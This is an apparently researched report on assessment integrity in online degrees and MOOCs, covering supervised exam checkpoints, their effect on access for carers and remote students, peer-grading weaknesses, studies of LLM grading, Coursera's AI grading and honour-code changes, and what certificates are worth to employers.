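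Nobody seems to have published the effect of supervised exams on enrolment in an online programme. The nearest figure comes from the campus economics course at Brown, where 27 of 86 students left before the supervised final. Of those, 22 had scored 100 on the take-home midterm, according to Fortune (2026). This is weak evidence about access, since the students already lived near the exam room and many probably left because they expected to fail. But it suggests that a fall in enrolment after a college introduces supervised exams could have more than one cause. Some of the missing students would be carers who couldn't travel, and others would never have intended to do the work. A college could roughly tell them apart by asking students why they withdrew and comparing how far they live from the nearest venue.

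In-person exams have other limits. University Affairs' *Reconsidering the value of exams in the age of AI* points out that secure exams take more planning and lead to more requests for accommodations, when the number of students entitled to them has already risen sharply at many universities. Speidel, a New Zealand academic, told RNZ (2025) that students could hack supposedly secure digital exams on campus.

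### A few checkpoints across a degree

A college can reduce the number of journeys to test centres by holding a supervised exam after every sixth course instead of in every course. In a degree with 24 courses, that would mean four sittings instead of 24. For someone with a 280-mile round trip, like the accountancy student who complained about test centres, total travel would fall from 6,720 miles to 1,120. Oral checks would also take less staff time. For 300 students, a ten-minute check in every course takes 1,200 staff hours over the degree, while four 20-minute conversations with each student take 400 and leave time for proper follow-up questions.

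Massey told RNZ that unsupervised essays and quizzes were part of a wider approach that validates students' work "at key points in their study". Australia's regulator presents degree-wide checkpoints as one of its three options. OES, a company that runs online degrees with universities, also favours evidence gathered across a whole programme.

Checkpoints have drawbacks because they provide so few measurements. In Topaz and Bahl's model of the Brown exams, luck shifts a score by about 7 points either way. Averaging 24 exams cuts this to about 1.4 points, but averaging four cuts it only to 3.5, which could decide whether a student near the pass mark passes. Colleges would therefore need to offer resits. Checkpoints also come late. A student could have an AI agent take the first six courses, then leave before the first checkpoint with six unverified grades on a transcript. A college could mark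 these grades as provisional until the student passes the checkpoint, and explain the label to other colleges.

A checkpoint exam has to cover six courses at once, so checkpoints suit professional degrees better than flexible ones. Nursing teachers can probably agree on what a student should be able to do by the end of the second year, but it is much harder to write one fair exam for students who chose freely among philosophy, statistics and marketing.

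### Who would be shut out?

Online courses exist largely for people who can't easily come to campus. The Australian government's higher education plan relies on online study to reach regional and rural students, carers, disabled people, poorer students and First Nations students, according to Future Campus' *Online Degrees and the QA Question Nobody Wants to Answer*. To sit an exam at a venue on a fixed weekday, a carer has to find and pay for cover, a shift worker has to give up wages, and a wheelchair user has to trust that the venue is accessible. Someone who can't manage this loses the qualification, however much they know.

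An unverified credential harms the learners who depend on it most, as Mills argued about courses that agents can complete. If employers trust the certificate less, applicants who have nothing else to show lose the most. A graduate with a well-known campus degree and family contacts may barely notice, while someone who studied at night because it was the only way to get a degree loses most of what they paid for.

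The need for trustworthy certificates is a strong reason to check what learners know, but it doesn't favour any particular method. A carer who can't reach an exam hall, for example, gains nothing from a more trustworthy certificate if she can't earn it. The briefing paper from a Sydney symposium on fully online degrees, which Massey attached to its interim plan, gives institutions three verification models to choose from. *We credential them, but we've never met them*, by the symposium's organiser, acknowledges how acute the problem of verification is when educators may never meet the students they assess.

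A sensible arrangement for an online degree would probably have few exam sittings, many local venues, weekend dates, and a live oral check by video for students with a good reason not to travel. Because the video option is less secure, students should have to apply for it, as people who want to take the law school admission test remotely now must. If five students in 100 use it, a little undetected cheating among them does the credential hardly any harm, but if half the class uses it, the college is relying on webcams again.

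## How have MOOC platforms changed grading and certificates?

Few of the secure assessment methods available to degree programmes suit a MOOC, because one course may have thousands of learners around the world, a handful of staff and no campus. The platform also earns money from certificates. Coursera's *Terms of Use* (2025) allowed someone who bought a single course to get a refund within seven days, but only until they earned the certificate. A stricter test that fails more paying learners costs the company money immediately, while any gain in employers' trust comes slowly.

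Since 2023, Coursera has started using an LLM to mark essays, rewritten its rules on AI, and built exam security tools aimed mainly at universities and employers. It merged with its rival Udemy in 2026, creating a company with 290 million registered learners and annual revenue of more than $1.5 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI course sign-ups remain high, micro-credentials gain traction* (2026).

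### Learners marking one another

Peer grading let MOOCs set essays and projects that no software could mark. On Coursera, learners submit a few paragraphs and then score several classmates' work against the instructor's marking guide. They see their own score only after they have marked enough submissions and enough classmates have marked their work. The final mark is usually the median, which limits the effect of one harsh marker. If three classmates give 2, 8 and 9, the learner gets 8.

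Because learners must mark others' work to see their own score, some mark without reading. Class Central, a search engine for online courses, described the results in 2021 in *The Problems of Peer Assessments at Scale*. Even a blank submission might pass. Submitting one also let a learner see classmates' work, then copy and resubmit it. Some learners formed WhatsApp groups to give each other good marks. Honest learners sometimes waited weeks for a score, which is expensive for anyone paying by the month.

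After reports of plagiarism in its early days, Coursera made learners tick a box with every peer-graded essay to certify that the answers were their own, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education.

In 2023, Pat Bowden of Class Central tested how carefully learners grade each other's work. For *Not Just Plagiarism*, she submitted empty or nearly empty work to six Coursera courses and checked ten classmates' submissions in each.

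| Course | Valid submissions by classmates, out of 10 | Peers who marked the empty work | Score and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UX Design | 8 | 2 | 15, pass |
| Creative Problem Solving | 5 | 5 | 4, fail |
| Gut Check | 10 | 2 | 0.5, fail |
| Greening the Economy | 10 | 3 | 2, fail |
| Create in Figma | 10 | 2 | 0, fail |
| Google Project Management Capstone | 9 | 2 | 9, fail |

Most classmates had done the work, with 52 of the 60 submissions valid, but the marking was much worse. Outside Creative Problem Solving, where Bowden reports only that the marks varied wildly, 4 of the 11 reviewers gave full marks for no work. In the capstone, one reviewer gave zero and the other gave full marks, and the average of 9 was below the 15 needed to pass.

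If 4 in 11 reviewers are that careless and a blank submission needs two of them to pass, it has about a 13% chance of passing on each attempt and about a 43% chance over four attempts. Eleven reviewers are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but unlimited resubmission clearly makes careless marking a bigger problem.

ChatGPT made even careful peer reviewers less useful, since they can spot a blank page but will rarely recognise an essay written by an LLM. A reviewer in a hurry can also have an LLM write the review.

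These weaknesses affected much of Coursera's catalogue. Class Central's *39% of Coursera Courses Have Peer Reviews* counted peer grading in 2,704 of 6,939 active courses.

### Can an LLM mark as well as a classmate?

*Grading Massive Open Online Courses Using Large Language Models* (Golchin, Garuda and colleagues, 2024) compared grading by two LLMs with grading by classmates and instructors in three astronomy MOOCs. The study used written work from ten learners per course and treated the marks of university professors, who did not know the peer grades, as correct. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 marked the same answers "step by step" with three sets of instructions. The first set contained the instructor's model answers, the second added the instructor's marking guide, and the third replaced that guide with one written by an LLM.

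The LLMs did best overall when given the model answers and the instructor's guide. The table shows the sum of the average marks for each question under those instructions.

| Course (maximum mark) | Instructors | Classmates | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory Astronomy (42) | 32.5 | 35.0 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Astrobiology (30) | 21.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| History and Philosophy of Astronomy (16) | 10.8 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 6.1 |

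GPT-4's marks were closer to the instructors' than classmates' marks were in all three courses. Classmates marked most generously, particularly in history and philosophy, where GPT-3.5 was far too harsh. Neither the models' nor the classmates' marks differed from the instructors' by a statistically significant amount, but ten learners are too few to detect any but large differences.

Comparing averages is also a weak test of marking. If an instructor gives two learners 9 and 3, and an LLM gives them 3 and 9, both average 6, but the LLM has reversed their ranking. Golchin and colleagues noticed that the LLMs tended to avoid very high and very low marks, which can leave the average unchanged while making good and bad work look more alike.

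One of their examples shows that GPT-4 can give the right total for a bad reason. A learner had to explain the advantages of large telescopes, say why astronomers put telescopes in space, and name at least two kinds of radiation beyond visible light. The instructor gave the answer 6 out of 9, and so did GPT-4 when it had the marking guide. But GPT-4 took two points off the last question for a lack of examples, although the answer began by listing gamma rays, X-rays, infrared and radio waves. It also gave one point for that question, although the guide allowed only 3, 2 or 0.

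These LLMs are several generations old, and today's probably make fewer such mistakes. But newer LLMs have also disagreed with one another as examiners in the oral exams at New York University and Illinois, so a platform still needs to compare an LLM's marks with instructors' marks for each learner.

### Coursera's AI grading

Coursera had already planned to have software mark some peer-graded work. Shah, Class Central's chief executive, described an earlier system that would learn from submissions people had marked as pass or fail. Coursera expected the system to handle 48% of the 1.9 million pieces of free-form text the company received each year.

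The LLM version followed in September 2024. According to Coursera's *AI Grading in Peer Reviews*, it had marked about 300,000 submissions in a trial, using the instructor's marking guide. These are the company's own figures:

| | Classmates | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passed at the first attempt | 88% | 72% |
| Average wait for a grade | 15 hours | within 1 minute |

The AI's marks averaged 3% lower than classmates' marks, and it was less likely to give full marks and more likely to give zero to work that met none of the criteria. It also gave learners 45 times as much feedback, an average of 326 characters. If Coursera counted classmates' comments the same way, they averaged about seven characters.

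Coursera presented the lower pass rate as a sign of "increased rigor". The lower rate shows that the AI was stricter, and Bowden's experience suggests that some strictness was overdue. But a marker that failed essays at random would also lower the pass rate. To show that the AI failed the right people, Coursera would have to compare the AI's marks with instructors' marks on the same work, and its announcement doesn't include that comparison.

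Learners seemed happy with AI grading, as only 7% switched to peer grading. Of those, 84% had not received a passing grade from the AI. If these percentages describe the same learners as the pass rate, about 6 in 100 learners failed and then switched, roughly a fifth of the 28 in 100 who failed at first. Coursera's staff checked such cases by hand to validate the AI's accuracy, but the company did not report the results.

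Vladimirova's *Evidence-led course design* has since described how the University of London, which uses the system, redesigned 16 of its most popular Coursera MOOCs and built 12 new ones in 2025. AI-assisted grading reduced the time learners spent waiting for classmates. The university did not report whether the marks were accurate, so its account supports Coursera's claim about speed but not its claim about rigour.

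The redesigned courses also include dialogue activities, in which Coursera's AI tutor asks learners a series of questions about a concept. In an analysis of more than 285 pieces of feedback on the AI tools, 79% of learners rated the dialogues "very useful", and 42.5% said the dialogues had challenged them to think in new ways, though learners who had given up were probably less likely to send feedback. Completion also improved, but the university changed the introductory material and the early activities at the same time, so the dialogues may explain only part of the improvement.

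### When AI marks what AI wrote

With AI grading, an essay can be submitted and graded without anyone reading it. A learner can paste the question and marking guide into a chatbot, submit the reply, and receive a grade from another LLM within a minute. If the essay fails, the learner can give the feedback to the chatbot and submit the revised version. At the 72% pass rate from Coursera's trial, about 92% of learners would pass within two attempts if those who failed the first had the same chance of passing the second.

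Marking against a list of criteria also favours answers written by LLMs. In the astronomy example, GPT-4 took off a point because the learner mentioned that large telescopes gather more light without saying that this was an advantage. A chatbot that had the marking guide would say so. A learner who understands telescopes but writes loosely could therefore score lower than one who doesn't understand them and copies a chatbot's answer.

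An LLM grader might also give higher marks to writing that resembles its own. A platform could check this by having an LLM reword essays that people wrote before ChatGPT, without changing their content, and comparing the marks for the two versions. If the reworded versions scored higher, honest learners would be losing marks for their style.

Going back to peer grading would not solve the problem, because classmates cannot reliably recognise AI text either. It would again let learners pick up ideas from reading classmates' work, but for learners who write their own essays, detailed comments within a minute are probably more useful than a seven-character comment the next day. AI grading is therefore easier to defend as a way of helping people learn than as the basis for a certificate.

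### The rules on AI

Coursera's old honour code consisted of four short promises, including one that all answers would be the learner's own work. Coursera replaced it on 13 March 2023, according to the archived text of its *Terms of Use* (2023). The new code named ChatGPT in its definition of contract cheating, which covered getting "another person or an automated tool" to create work for a course. It also defined plagiarism to include work "paraphrased, translated or otherwise modified using automated means", which could apply to someone who wrote an essay in Portuguese and translated it with software.

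Coursera later moved AI to a different clause of its honour code. By 2026 the code listed generative AI tools among unauthorised materials, which learners may not use "unless expressly permitted", according to *Unauthorized AI Tool Use Prohibited* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Contract Cheating Prohibited* shows that the definition of contract cheating now covers only work by another person. The change lets instructors set tasks that use AI without contradicting the platform's rules, but the ban applies if they have not mentioned AI.

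Penalties depend on the kind of misconduct, its severity, the stakes of the assessment and the learner's record. Coursera can also refuse refunds to people who break the code. The university decides the penalties in degree programs. Fair enforcement is difficult on a platform this large. In a comment on Class Central's 2021 article, one learner complained that Coursera had flagged an assignment as copied when the task was to reproduce two of the instructor's figures exactly. The learner could find no one to discuss it with in person, only an email address and an unanswered chat line.

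Other platforms have drawn the line in different places:

- edX summarises its honour code as a promise to work alone, keep one account, share no passwords and post no answers. The summary does not mention AI. A guide for course teams, 2U/edX's *AI and Academic Integrity in the Generative AI Era*, encourages them to treat AI as a means of innovation as well as a risk.
- MIT's own platform is stricter. Using an LLM to complete coursework is cheating, according to MIT Learn's *Can I use AI tools to help complete my Universal AI coursework*, which directs learners to AskTIM, an assistant that explains the material and is not meant to do the work.
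- Udacity, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, forbids uses of AI that get around a programme's learning outcomes. It can remove offenders permanently without a refund, and expects its definition of acceptable use to change.

Udacity's rule is the hardest to apply, because learners have to work out which uses defeat the purpose of an exercise. MIT's is the clearest, but nothing stops a learner from using ChatGPT anyway. In the 2014–15 MOOC experiment, an honour code did not appear to reduce cheating even when candidates had to search for the answers.

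### Security tools, mostly for universities

In 2024 Coursera also announced a set of integrity features. As Maggioncalda, in *Coursera launches a new suite of Academic Integrity features*, explained, they included:

- question banks, so that learners receive different versions of a test;
- locks that keep graded items closed until the learner has gone through the readings, videos and labs;
- limits on time and on the number of attempts;
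- proctoring, a lockdown browser and a check for text that matches earlier submissions;
- a written "viva", in which an LLM reads a submission, asks questions about it and sends the instructor an analysis.

Maggioncalda, then Coursera's chief executive, presented these measures as ways to verify learning, but he gave no evidence of how much cheating they prevented. Some were designed for older problems. Question banks hinder people who share answers more than people who use an LLM. Locks do little to stop an AI agent, but they make honest learners sit through material they already know.

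The written viva was the newest idea because each learner gets questions about their own submission. Like other typed vivas, it is secure only if someone supervises it.

Most people taking an open MOOC would not have encountered these tools at first. *Update on Coursera's AI and Academic Integrity Play*, an On EdTech article based on an interview with Coursera's chief content officer, Marni Baker Stein, reported that the company intended them for campus, corporate and government customers. Coursera was testing them with universities in India and Malaysia and a few in the United States. Stein said that AI would make integrity checks affordable in places such as India, where cost matters a great deal.

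The newsletter On EdTech doubted that Coursera was well placed to run its own proctoring. It listed false alarms, trouble recognising people from some ethnic groups, and virtual cameras that feed the software a fake picture, and added that generative AI is expensive to provide. It also saw a case for the plan, because no other company had combined question writing, marking and supervision. The newsletter remained undecided, and its doubts were based on experience of the market, since nobody had published a test of the tools.

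### An earlier experiment with a separate exam

In most MOOCs, the questions that help people learn also count towards the certificate, so anyone who wants the certificate has a reason to copy the answers. In 2016, the biology team at MITx, which makes MIT's open courses, tried separating practice from certification. Learners could watch the videos and practise for no credit, and a "competency exam" decided who passed.

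In *The effects of assessment design on academic dishonesty*, Alexandron, Wiltrout and colleagues (2023) analysed the click records of 559 learners on the paid, identity-checked track across four consecutive runs of the introductory biology course on edX. They used algorithms from earlier studies to estimate cheating and engagement. Under the competency exam, cheating fell, and learners used the videos and practice questions as much as before. Learners also put off more of their work, and a smaller share earned certificates.

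The steady engagement is the most useful result, because instructors often worry that nobody will do ungraded homework. Verified learners had paid, though, so they may have been unusually keen. The delays make sense, since a busy person without weekly marks has no deadline until the exam. The fall in certificates is harder to interpret. It could reflect fewer certificates going to cheats, more honest learners leaving the work too late, or both. The researchers also compared separate runs of a course rather than assigning learners at random, so other differences between the runs could have affected the results.

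Basing the certificate on a single exam and leaving practice ungraded suits the problem of generative AI better than the problem it was designed for. Learners gain nothing by giving ungraded practice to an AI agent, so instructors can freely allow AI in it. But the certificate then depends entirely on the exam, and an LLM could now answer an unsupervised biology exam. The platform would have to pay to supervise one exam per learner, which is much cheaper than supervising every quiz, and it might sell fewer certificates.

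### What is a certificate worth now?

The most favorable figures come from Coursera, which sells the certificates. Ashutosh Gupta, its managing director for India and Asia Pacific, told Business Standard about a June 2026 survey of employers whose staff had taken its micro-credentials, which are short courses in a specific skill. Nearly 94% of the employers said these employees could command higher salaries than their peers. Gupta also said salary offers rose by nearly 15%.

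Employers' opinions are relevant because employers set salaries, but the survey asked people who already employed Coursera learners, and they may think better of the courses than other employers do. A higher salary also does not show that the certificate caused it, because people who study in their spare time are often ambitious in other ways and might have earned more without it. A better test would be to send employers matched job applications that differ only in the certificate and count the invitations to interview.

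Even a real salary gain from certificates would not show what employers think they are paying for. A manager may see a certificate in data analysis as a sign of interest in the subject, which would still be worth something if an LLM had helped with the exercises. If the manager takes it as proof that the applicant can analyse data, it is much weaker evidence than it was in 2022, unless the learner sat a supervised exam.

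Universities are more cautious about credit, and Coursera has to meet their standards. It was the first online learning platform that the American Council on Education (ACE) named an Authorized Instructional Platform, and Maggioncalda said this would make it easier for universities to recognise its courses for credit. But when Coursera launched AI grading, it excluded courses that count towards degrees on its platform, so an LLM's mark could help someone earn some certificates but not a degree. Coursera gave no reason for the exclusion, though universities may have wanted to keep control of their own marking.

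The University of London is building sequences of MOOCs that lead into its degrees, with virtual labs and AI-supported assessments. A university that admits students this way can find out within a term or two whether they learned the material, if it supervises their exams. An employer can instead ask an applicant with a data analysis certificate to spend half an hour analysing some data.
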